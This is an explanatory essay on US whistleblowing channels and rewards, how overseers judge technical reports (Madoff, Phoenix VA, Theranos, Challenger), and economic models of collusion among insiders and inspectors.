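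Dellinger used the time to challenge the administration's mass dismissals of probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a post. At his request, the Board temporarily reinstated six of them and then thousands more at the Department of Agriculture. On 1 March Judge Jackson ruled that Dellinger's own dismissal was unlawful. Four days later an appeals court allowed Trump to remove him while it reviewed her ruling, and Dellinger dropped the case the next day. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a future Special Counsel would have little chance of winning a similar case.

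OSC then filed a brief with the Board opposing the probationary employees, arguing that agencies may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. That may be the better reading of the law, since probationary employees have few rights. But OSC had reversed its position on the same dismissals within months, after the President replaced its head. An employee thinking of reporting one of the President's appointees has to consider that OSC may not take her side.

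### Waiting for the Secretary

Some whistleblowers take complaints of retaliation to their department's IG instead. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), contractors' employees and uniformed members of the Coast Guard can also do this, according to POGO's *DHS Treatment of Whistleblowers Under Investigation by GAO*.

In *Whistleblower Protection* (September 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined how long these complaints take. The report covers the 73 retaliation investigations that the DHS IG's office both opened and closed between fiscal 2018 and 2025. More than half of them, 39, took over three years. These figures may understate the delays because they exclude investigations still open at the end of that period.

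The IG's staff told GAO that some cases were complex, that the office was short-staffed, and that they had put thoroughness ahead of speed. The office's policy required timely reviews, but the office had never defined "timely" or checked whether it was meeting the goal.

The investigators confirmed retaliation in 11 of the 73 cases. By law, the Secretary of Homeland Security then had 30 days to decide whether to remedy the retaliation, and missed the deadline in all 11. By May 2026 the Secretary had agreed to act in five cases and had not decided the other six. The 11 whistleblowers had waited between four months and more than two years for a decision, in addition to the time the investigation took. Department officials told GAO that no one was responsible for making sure the Secretary looked at such cases in time.

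These 11 people had already done the hardest part, persuading an independent investigator that they were right, but the head of the department that had retaliated against them had not made a decision. Delay also makes a remedy less valuable. An employee who gets her job back after four years has had to find other work or sell her house in the meantime, and her former colleagues have had four years to decide whether they would report anything themselves. In the Partnership for Public Service's survey, only 23% of respondents at Customs and Border Protection and 18% at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, both parts of DHS, were confident that they could report illegal acts without retribution.

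### Paying for information

Remedies for retaliation can at best return a whistleblower to the position she was in before she reported, while a reward can leave her better off. The United States has two large programmes that pay rewards.

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because contractors were cheating the Union army. The act lets a private person sue anyone who has defrauded the federal government, on the government's behalf, and keep part of the money. Lawyers call these *qui tam* suits. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, though it often takes years. If it takes over, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, she can pursue the case alone and receive 25% to 30% of any recovery.

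A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Suppose a hospital overcharges Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by $4 million. It would owe $12 million before penalties, and a whistleblowing nurse awarded a 20% share would receive $2.4 million.

In fiscal 2025 whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits, a record, according to the Justice Department. Settlements and judgments under the Act, including cases the government started itself, came to more than $6.8 billion.

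Most of the channels described so far depend on an official who may ignore the report. This one is unusual because the whistleblower has the right to carry on alone and put her evidence before a judge. The Justice Department can still ask the court to dismiss her suit, and judges normally agree.

That right has provoked a constitutional challenge. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and other companies in 2019, alleging that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare. The government did not take over the case. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it because Zafirov had appointed herself. Mizelle ruled that a person who sues for the United States uses executive power and is therefore an officer, whom the President, a department head or a court must appoint.

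Several appeals courts had upheld such suits. Defenders of the suits point out that the first Congress passed similar laws, that a whistleblower holds no office and brings only one case, and that the government can end the suit. Zafirov and the government both appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in December 2025. The challengers can now also cite the reasoning in *Slaughter* that anyone who uses executive power must answer to the President.

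The newer programme avoids this problem because officials decide whether to bring the case. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has paid people whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. Whistleblowers can also lower their risk of retaliation by reporting anonymously through a lawyer.

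A whistleblower who reports to the SEC depends on the agency's willingness to pursue the case and pay her. Awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and just over $60 million, shared by 48 people, in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, so the fall is less dramatic than it looks. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to the same site's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, but Whistleblower Network News notes that the money was unevenly divided and that the SEC was still approving smaller awards than in earlier years.

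### Whether rewards work

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010). The paper examines who exposed 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators were also important.

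In 82% of the cases where an employee was named, that person said that after reporting the fraud they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. This is far worse than the result of the federal survey, partly because these were major frauds that became public and partly because the study could include people who had lost their jobs.

The study compared industries to see whether money made a difference. The government pays for much of American health care, so health care employees can often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in industries where such suits were not available. Other things could contribute to the gap. For example, billing fraud may be easier for a nurse or a clerk to notice than false accounting is for a factory worker. The study also covers only frauds that somebody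 discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), came closer to measuring the effect of the money itself. It used differences in how federal courts had interpreted the False Claims Act, which made suing more rewarding in some places than in others. Whistleblowers filed more suits where they could expect more money. The Justice Department also investigated those suits for longer and took over a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

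The last three results are the most relevant to the quality of reports. If higher rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, the department would probably have dropped more of those cases sooner. Companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial, so a settlement doesn't prove guilt. But the department has little reason to take over a suit that its own lawyers think is baseless.

### False reports and late ones

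Critics worry that rewards will encourage people to invent wrongdoing. Both programmes limit this by paying only a share of the money recovered, so a false report earns nothing unless it survives an investigation and then a settlement or a trial. If an honest report had a 10% chance of a $1.5 million award and a false one had a 0.1% chance, the honest report would be worth $150,000 on average and the false one $1,500. Someone who lies also risks prosecution, and a court can make a person who brings a clearly frivolous suit under the False Claims Act pay the defendant's legal costs.

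Bad reports can still waste a lot of time, because sending a tip to the SEC takes almost no effort. In fiscal 2024 the agency received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A flood of tips from so few people is easy to recognise, but a few thousand plausible, mistaken tips from different people would be harder to handle, since somebody has to read each one.

A more serious objection is that rewards can encourage whistleblowers to delay reporting, because a reward that is a share of the damages grows as the fraud grows. Suppose a company overcharges the government by $1 million a month, and a whistleblower expects 20% of triple damages. Each month she waits adds $600,000 to her expected award, so after a year she could expect $7.2 million.

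The False Claims Act discourages this delay by letting only the first person to sue over a particular fraud claim a share, so someone who waits may lose everything to a colleague. In this example, waiting for the thirteenth month pays only if the chance that someone else sues during that month is below about 8%. She would be foolish to wait if twenty people in the billing department know about the fraud, but the rule gives her no reason to hurry if she is the only one. The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but officials first have to find out when the whistleblower learned of the violation.

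### Wrongdoing that recovers no money

A reward based on recovered money pays nothing when there is no money to recover. The FBI's omissions in the Carter Page applications harmed Page's privacy and misled a court, but they led to no fine that a whistleblower could share. Reporting copied bridge readings would also earn no reward, unless a contractor had billed the government for them. Overseers most need insiders' help with dangers and false assurances, but the two big programmes mostly reward reports of fraud.

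Federal employees can receive smaller awards. An agency's IG may pay an employee whose disclosure saved money, but no more than $10,000 or 1% of the saving, whichever is less. Even if the engineer were certain to receive the full $10,000, her expected gain would rise only to $30,000, a quarter of her expected loss.

In May 2025 OSC adopted a policy of encouraging agencies to pay whistleblowers in suitable cases. It has since recommended awards for the whistleblowers in the Pacific mines case and for others who reported broken elevators and fire suppression systems at an Agriculture Department research centre. OSC can only recommend an award, and the agency that the whistleblower reported decides whether to pay it.

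## When the recipient cannot judge the report

Stronger protection and larger rewards for whistleblowers would probably produce more reports, but an overseer who lacks expertise may be unable to tell sound warnings from mistaken ones.

### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker who also managed other people's money, ran a Ponzi scheme. He paid earlier investors with money from later ones and invented the profits. He told clients that he bought shares in large companies and limited the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. He confessed in December 2008. Senators put the losses at $50 billion, which includes invented profits.

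The SEC had been receiving warnings about Madoff since 1992. Kotz (2009), the SEC's IG, reported his office's findings to a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. After searching about 3.7 million emails and questioning 122 people, the office found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff and knew of two 2001 articles that questioned his returns. SEC staff carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none uncovered the fraud.

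The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who worked for a Boston investment firm until 2004. He sent the SEC versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last listed about 30 warning signs, such as Madoff's impossibly steady profits and the unrealistic volume of options he claimed to trade. Markopolos thought the explanation was "highly likely" to be a Ponzi scheme and unlikely to be front running, in which a broker trades for himself just before carrying out a customer's order that will move the price.

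Markopolos did not work for Madoff, so most of the obstacles insiders face did not apply to him. He had no job at the firm to lose, and he reached the right regulator three times. The main remaining risk was that the SEC could not judge what he sent. The case is an imperfect test because an outsider can offer only inferences, whereas an employee who printed the false account statements could have told the SEC where to find them.

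*Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), the record of the Senate Banking Committee hearing at which both men testified, describes what happened to the 2005 complaint. The SEC's Boston office understood it and wanted an investigation. Madoff was in New York, so the head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to stress its importance. A couple of weeks later, Boston staff checked that someone had taken the case.

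The New York investigators doubted the complaint almost immediately. They discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider, and they suspected he wanted a bounty. A careful reading of the complaint would have removed that suspicion, because he could have earned a bounty only for front running, which he thought was an unlikely explanation. They also turned down his offers to provide more evidence.

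None of these investigators had worked on a Ponzi scheme, and they did not ask colleagues who had. Kotz described the SEC's enforcement lawyers as smart, hard-working generalists. They spent most of the investigation on side issues, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. When Madoff told them he had a gut feel for the market, they accepted this because they did not know how extraordinary his timing would have to be.

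The SEC's staff could have exposed Madoff without understanding options. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps central records of who holds American shares, and Madoff could not alter them. After he confessed, the staff of Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, asked DTC for its records for particular dates. They compared these with the statements Madoff had sent to customers and saw at once that he had not made anything like the trades he claimed. Kotz told the senators that a single phone call or letter would have been enough.

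SEC staff came close to making this check several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In the first of two overlapping examinations in 2004 and 2005, examiners drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulatory body. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
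- In the other examination, an official asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use about certain trades. It replied that there had been no activity in his account. The official did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
- After Markopolos's 2005 complaint, the investigators learned from the NASD that Madoff had no options positions on a particular date, and took it no further. They also drafted a letter to the European firms with which he claimed to trade, but decided not to send it.

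Expertise would have helped with the worry about too much data, because an experienced fraud investigator would have known that a man who makes no trades leaves very few records to review. It also took some knowledge to see that asking DTC would settle the matter, although anyone could have understood the answer.

Lack of expertise was only part of the problem. Some SEC staff did understand the complaint, but they worked in Boston. Consultants working for the SEC's IG found that the examiners had made critical mistakes in nearly every aspect of their examinations. Kotz also blamed deference to Madoff's reputation and pressure to finish examinations and move on. Two offices ran overlapping examinations, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff mentioned it. Kotz found no evidence of bribery or of interference by senior officials.

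The failed examinations made matters worse because Madoff used them to reassure hesitant investors. One sophisticated hedge fund investor had read Markopolos's complaint but felt sure that Madoff was honest, assuming that the SEC had looked into it carefully. If the SEC had ignored every complaint, that investor might have been more cautious.

### Waiting lists in Phoenix

In Phoenix, Arizona, insiders reported something much easier to understand. Staff at the local Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system were hiding how long patients waited for appointments. The main complainants were two doctors: Samuel Foote, who had retired, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran one of the clinics.

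One of the tricks used the "desired date", which is the day a patient asks to be seen. The VA counted the wait from that date. Suppose a veteran phones on 1 March and wants the earliest possible appointment, which is on 24 June. He will wait 115 days, but if the scheduler enters 24 June as his desired date, the recorded wait is zero.

The IG's staff checked a sample of 226 first appointments and found an average wait of 115 days, while the official data showed 24, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). The staff also found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list, so their recorded wait had not started. The hospital's leaders had understated waiting times in their own performance appraisals, which could affect their bonuses and pay.

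When the VA Office of Inspector General published its final report three months later, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the number missing from the list had passed 3,500. The office had also interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said they had entered wrong desired dates, and 28 said they had printed or received patients' details for scheduling, which some had kept in their desks for days or weeks.

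Following this evidence requires only subtracting one date from another. The most serious allegation was much harder to settle. A whistleblower said that 40 veterans had died while waiting, but did not provide their names. Hospital records showed that 40 people had died while on the official list over about a year, but some people on any long waiting list will die of causes that an earlier appointment could not have prevented.

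A team that included physicians reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 whose care had suffered clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. A layperson could check one fact in the complaint, but even doctors with full access to the records could not conclusively confirm its claim that delays had caused deaths.

The Phoenix case also shows that understanding a problem does not make an overseer act on it. Since 2005, the IG had sent the VA Secretary and Congress 18 reports on scheduling failures and long waits at VA hospitals. In January 2012 and May 2013, the VA's regional director reported that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules. Also in May 2013, a senior VA official waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed those rules. The overseers had the facts and could understand them, but the Secretary did not order a national audit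 until May 2014, after the story reached the national press.

The publicity brought in about 445 allegations about other VA facilities, and the IG opened investigations at 93 sites. Establishing even simple facts on this scale can take a lot of work. For a related investigation, the VA Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 237 current and former employees and reviewed about a million emails and other files. Problems at Phoenix continued despite the attention. In July 2015 a confidential complainant made new allegations about how staff there handled requests for specialist care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Consult Management Issues* ended with 14 more recommendations.

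### Laboratory inspectors at Theranos

The blood-testing company Theranos is the best example of insiders reaching someone who could understand them. It claimed it could run tests on far less blood than other laboratories needed, and investors valued it at $9 billion. Some employees saw that its machines gave unreliable results.

One of them, Tyler Shultz, told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State who sat on the company's board. George Shultz did not believe him. He had a doctorate in economics but knew little about blood tests, and the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was very persuasive.

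In September 2015 another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. CMS sent inspectors who knew what a laboratory's records should look like. They finished inspecting the company's laboratory in Newark, California, on 23 December 2015.

CMS listed the deficiencies in a letter of 25 January 2016. The worst were in haematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, and put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) explains that CMS uses this term when a laboratory's failings have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury or death. According to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*, only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a deficiency of this kind in haematology. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016, and in 2022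 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Cheung may not deserve all the credit for the inspection. Dark Daily (2016) quotes a letter in which CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly routine. But expert inspectors can still need an insider to tell them where to look, and an earlier inspection without one had failed. That inspection was in December 2013, Fortune (2016) reported, and Theranos went on testing patients' blood for two more years. The journalist John Carreyrou later reported that the company had kept the 2013 inspector away from the room where it used its own machines.

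### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold to hold back the burning gas. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

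NASA's rocket managers attacked this reasoning on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes alone, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection to the launch. The next morning hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

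Most of those who overruled the engineers were engineers themselves. They understood the warning and had some reason to doubt it. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on one of the warmest launches, and Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for a delay, admitted he could not quantify the danger.

The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan puts less weight on motives and argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely. On her account, expertise contributed to the failure because the experts had learned together to accept the risk.

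The commission also found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard that the engineers had objected. They could easily have understood that fact.

The commission then compared O-ring damage on cold and warm flights, which nobody had presented that night. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damage, so they missed how often warm flights had none. A manager with no engineering training could have asked for that count.

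### What a better sorter is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the recipient's skill can matter. OSC received 2,535 disclosures in fiscal 2025. Nobody knows how many were serious, but suppose 10% were. Suppose also that a weak sorter recognises 60% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, while an expert recognises 90% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Weak sorter | Expert sorter |
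|---|---|---|
| Serious reports passed on | 152 | 228 |
| Other reports passed on | 456 | 114 |
| Total passed on | 608 | 342 |
| Share of the total that is serious | 25% | 67% |
| Serious reports missed | 101 | 25 |

Suppose investigators have time for only 23 cases, the number OSC referred that year, and choose them at random from the reports passed on. They would get about 6 serious cases from the weak sorter's reports and about 15 from the expert's.

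Most of this improvement comes from rejecting bad reports. A sorter who caught 60% of the serious reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would pass on a pile that was 57% serious, while one who caught 90% but wrongly flagged 20% would pass on a pile that was only 33% serious. Nine in ten reports in this example are not serious, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds many to the pile.

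Adding more weak sorters is of limited help because each one also discards serious reports. If a second sorter reviewed the 608 reports and made mistakes independently of the first, about 180 would remain, half of them serious, but the two sorters together would have discarded 64% of all the serious reports. A second sorter that tended to make the same mistakes as the first would help even less.

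These rates are guesses, and the results are sensitive to them. If only 1% of the reports were serious, even the expert's pile would be about 85% false alarms. By 2009 the SEC was receiving more than 700,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year, and it may have been closer to that situation. In a draft recommendation, Kotz proposed that someone experienced in a tip's subject review it before the SEC decides to drop it. That would use scarce experts where a serious report is most likely to be missed.

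### Choosing between two experts

A recipient who cannot follow a technical dispute can still look for signs of who is more likely to be right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined these signs in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a novice who must choose between two people who both claim to be experts and who contradict each other. Much of what they tell her is "esoteric", meaning that only someone with the right training can tell whether it is true. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople's trust in experts is bound to be partly blind. Goldman hoped to do better, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

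- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including through degrees and licences
- signs that an expert has an interest in one answer or is biased
- each expert's past record of being right

Suppose the bridge engineer who doubts her agency's formula for metal fatigue takes her concern to a congressional committee, and the agency denies it. Nearly everyone who understands metal fatigue works for the agency.

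The committee's staff cannot assess the arguments, but they can see who answers objections and who avoids them. Goldman thinks the expert who does better in such a debate may well be the better expert. But an agency can give fifty people a month to prepare its answers, and some people are just good talkers. Madoff told junior examiners stories for hours and dropped names. Contradictions are a more reliable sign, and staff can notice them without understanding options. SEC staff caught Madoff in several almost immediately.

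In this example, the committee can learn very little from how many experts agree. Fifty agency engineers may support the formula because they have each tested it, or because they all learned it from the same manual and report to the same manager. Goldman himself points out that people who repeat a leader's opinion add nothing to the case for it.

Degrees and licences don't help the recipient much either, because the engineer and her opponents probably have the same ones. The people best able to judge which of them is more capable also work for the agency.

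Interests are easier for a novice to assess, since anyone can understand money and careers. The agency would be embarrassed if its formula were wrong, so the committee should trust its denial less, though the engineer may still be wrong. If the committee distrusts everyone with an interest in the answer, it may have nobody left to ask. Novices also misread motives, as the New York investigators did when they suspected Markopolos of wanting a bounty.

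Past records are the most promising of the five, because a claim that only experts can assess at first can later become one that anybody can check. Only someone with training can work out that an eclipse will happen on a certain day next year, but on that day everyone can see whether it does. If the engineer predicted cracks in three bridges and inspectors later found them, the committee has good reason to listen to her about a fourth.

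Judging people by their track records works badly for rare disasters, because those who deny the danger look right until one happens. The shuttle had returned from all 24 of its flights before the *Challenger* accident, and Madoff's clients had received steady profits for years. A track record is also useful only if someone wrote down the predictions, and the agency holds most of the files.

When one side employs nearly all the experts, the committee can still learn something from contradictions, interests and past predictions that came true. Goldman described his conclusion as mixed even for a novice facing two experts, and someone facing one expert and a large department is worse off.

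### Outside help and evidence anyone can check

Overseers who cannot judge a report can hire people who understand its subject, as Kotz did when he brought in consultants who knew hedge funds and complex fraud. The VA's IG put physicians on the Phoenix team. In the Madoff case, the expertise was easy to find. Several private firms had looked into Madoff before investing and decided that investing with him would be unwise. They relied on the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed, and they had no legal power to demand information. People in the industry told Kotz that they would have been willing to advise the SEC if it had asked.

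It didn't ask for help, which shows one limit of this solution: a recipient must know enough to realise that it needs help. It must then choose an adviser, and if two advisers disagree, it faces Goldman's problem again. Independent advisers are also easier to find in finance, where thousands of people understand options, than in fields such as nuclear weapons design, where almost everyone with the right knowledge works for the government or its contractors. Anyone else would need a security clearance before reading the complaint.

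An overseer can also ask insiders for evidence that it can check itself. Some kinds of report make this much easier than others.

| What the insider reports | What a layperson can do | What may still need an expert |
|---|---|---|
| False dates or numbers, as in Phoenix | Compare them with another record | Deciding whether they caused harm |
| Trades that never happened, as with Madoff | Ask an independent body for its records | Knowing which body to ask |
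| A skipped test or inspection | Ask for the record that the rules require | Deciding how much the test mattered |
| An unreliable machine, as at Theranos | Send it samples with known answers | Designing a fair test |
| A pattern in past failures, as before *Challenger* | Count failures under each condition | Explaining the pattern |
| A flawed formula or design | Very little until something fails | Almost everything |

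Asking for records works only if they come from someone independent. The SEC's examiners looked at DTC's records in 1992, but Madoff had supplied them. After the scandal, the SEC began requiring its examiners to routinely confirm with outside parties that clients' assets exist.

During the *Challenger* investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, performed a test that people could understand without knowing any engineering. At a televised hearing in February 1986, he squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it in iced water. When he released the rubber, it did not spring back for several seconds.

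But Feynman was a Nobel Prize winner, and he had a hint from an insider. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, later said that the astronaut Sally Ride, another member, had quietly given him a sheet of NASA data on how O-rings stiffened in the cold. To protect her, Kutyna steered Feynman towards the idea without saying where it came from. An insider and a physicist were needed to find the right experiment, even though the public could judge its result.

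An overseer who accepts only simple facts may also end up with trivial ones. One examiner told Kotz's office that the typical SEC examiner would enter a room full of dead bodies and notice that the clocks were ten minutes fast.

Sometimes there is no time for any test, as on the night before the launch. An overseer can still decide in advance what to do when nobody can tell who is right. Thiokol's engineers later testified that NASA seemed to expect them to prove the launch was unsafe, when they were used to having to prove it was safe. Nobody would have needed to understand rubber to apply a rule that postponed any launch until someone had answered the engineers' objection. Suppose a day's delay costs $1 million and losing a shuttle costs $3 billion, not counting the crew. The delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing a loss.

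A rule that stops work whenever staff object suits decisions that can be postponed without much harm. Delaying a rocket launch until the afternoon usually does little harm, but delaying a vaccine during an epidemic could kill people. If staff raised 300 objections a year, an agency that stopped work for each one would hardly ever finish anything, so someone would again have to decide which objections to take seriously.

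## What several reports prove when insiders may collude

An overseer who cannot judge one insider's objection may wait to see how many others raise it, because several reports seem far more convincing than one and counting them takes no expertise. But five engineers who say that a bridge is unsafe add little to what the overseer could learn from one of them if they are friends, have all heard the same rumour, or were told what to say.

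### Counting reports

Let s be the probability that an insider reports wrongdoing that really happened, and f the probability that she reports wrongdoing that did not. Let c be the probability of a common cause, which is a shared trait, loyalty or instruction that makes all n insiders report, or stay silent, together. If all n of them report, the strength of the evidence is

[cs + (1 − c)sⁿ] / [cf + (1 − c)fⁿ]

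The numerator is the probability of receiving all n reports if the wrongdoing happened. With probability c, the insiders act as one person, who reports with probability s, which gives the term cs. With probability 1 − c, they decide separately and all report with probability sⁿ, which gives the term (1 − c)sⁿ. The denominator is the same calculation for the case where nothing happened, with f in place of s. The ratio is how many times likelier the reports are if the accusation is true than if it is false.

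With s at 0.8 and f at 0.1, a single report has a likelihood ratio (s/f) of 8. Five independent reports have a combined ratio of 8⁵, or 32,768. If there is an even chance that the five reports have a common cause, the ratio is only about 11.3.

The table applies this to an overseer who thought at first that the accusation had a 1% chance of being true.

| Chance of a common cause | Strength of five agreeing reports | Chance that the accusation is true |
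|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 329 | 77% |
| 10% | 37 | 27% |
| 50% | 11.3 | 10% |
| 100% | 8 | 7% |

Even a 1% chance that five reports have a common cause removes 99% of their strength as evidence. If five people decide separately, and each has a 10% chance of making the same false report, all five will make it only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 1% chance that they act as one, and a 10% chance that they are wrong when they do, they will all make the false report that way once in 1,000 cases. So if the accusation is false, the five reports are far more likely to have a common cause than to be independent.

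More reports do not solve the problem. If there is an even chance that the reports have a common cause, the strength of the evidence is 13.1 with two agreeing reports, 11.3 with five and 8.1 with twenty. It falls because somebody is usually too frightened or too busy to report, so twenty independent insiders would all report real wrongdoing only about 1% of the time. Complete agreement in a large group is therefore a sign of coordination.

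For the same reason, reports from four of five insiders can be stronger evidence than reports from all five. In this model a common cause produces either five reports or none, so one insider's silence rules out a common cause, and the strength of the evidence rises to about 910. Conspirators who knew this could tell one member to stay silent.

The formula may also give the reports too much weight, because it assumes that a group acting together is no more likely to be wrong than one person. If the common cause is a grudge against a manager, the group might make a false report 40% of the time. Five reports would then give only about 2.8, much less than one report from an ordinary colleague.

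An overseer can rarely measure c, but she can ask each insider separately how he knows. The four judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page all relied on what the FBI had chosen to put in the applications, so their approvals were not four independent opinions. Five engineers who each took their own readings are more independent than five who read the same memo, and a layperson can find out which they did.

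A common cause can also keep everybody silent. Copies of one person might share such a cause from the start, but among ordinary people somebody usually has to create it with favours or threats.

### Paying an inspector to see nothing

The standard model of bought silence comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. It describes a three-level organisation in which a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal.

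In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty parts to the factory's owner. The owner can see that the parts have arrived but not how good they are.

If the worker and the engineer cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer the same salary whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie. She can then pay the worker less when the engineer finds more faults, and she knows as much as if she had inspected the parts herself.

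This arrangement fails if the worker and the engineer can make secret deals. The worker earns more if the engineer reports fewer faults, and the engineer's salary is the same however many he reports, so the worker can pay him part of the gain to keep the count low. In the extreme case, the engineer always reports whatever suits the two of them, and the owner would do better not to employ him.

That result depends on two strong assumptions, that the engineer can always understate the number of faults and that the owner never learns anything else about quality. If customers later return the bad parts, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the returns, which gives him a reason to be strict.

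The 1986 article uses the milder assumption that the supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing, and that he can hide proof but cannot forge it. The principal can then keep him honest by paying him more for the proof than the agent would pay him to hide it.

Suppose a contractor will lose $50,000 if an inspector reports a cracked weld. The contractor would pay up to that much to prevent the report. Bribes are awkward to hand over and risky to accept, so each dollar the contractor spends may be worth only 60 cents to the inspector. The inspector can then gain at most $30,000 by hiding the crack, so a reward of slightly more than that for each proven crack will get him to report it.

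If the government raises the penalty to $500,000 to deter contractors, the reward must rise to $300,000, because the contractor would now pay up to ten times as much for the inspector's silence. Heavier penalties therefore make honest inspection more expensive. Tirole concludes that the possibility of collusion limits the incentives an organisation can use and pushes it towards impersonal rules, which leave supervisors fewer decisions that someone could bribe them to change.

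Rewarding an inspector for proof is also dangerous if he can fake it. He could invent cracks, or threaten to unless the contractor pays him.

A second inspector can make it more expensive for the contractor to buy silence. If both inspectors find the crack, he has to pay each of them, and a reward of just over $15,000 for whoever reports first is enough to stop him. But this works only if the inspectors bargain separately. If they negotiate as a pair, he can offer them $30,000 worth of favours to share, which is more than the reward. Their joint bargaining is a common cause that, here too, makes two insiders act as one.

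The agent can also pay the supervisor not to inspect, which leaves the supervisor with no evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it when inspection takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. It matters more when inspection is slow and usually finds nothing.

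Inspectors general (IGs) and their staff receive a salary whatever they find, like the engineer in Tirole's easy case, so they have no reason to invent problems, but a small favour could be enough to make them overlook one. Tirole expects that most such favours are not money. An agency can offer an auditor quick answers, friendly meetings and perhaps a job later. Sinnar suggested that some IGs hold back their strongest proposals to keep the goodwill of agency staff. Although nobody involved would call it a bribe, this would be a trade of the same kind.

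Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier for evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise. In 1963 Crozier published studies of a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. He found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own workshops, because they mostly took their workers' side. This is only suggestive, since a foreman may defend his workers because he thinks they are right.

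Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion between insiders easier, because each side can trust the other to return a favour later. He thinks this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why some governments rotate civil servants between posts.

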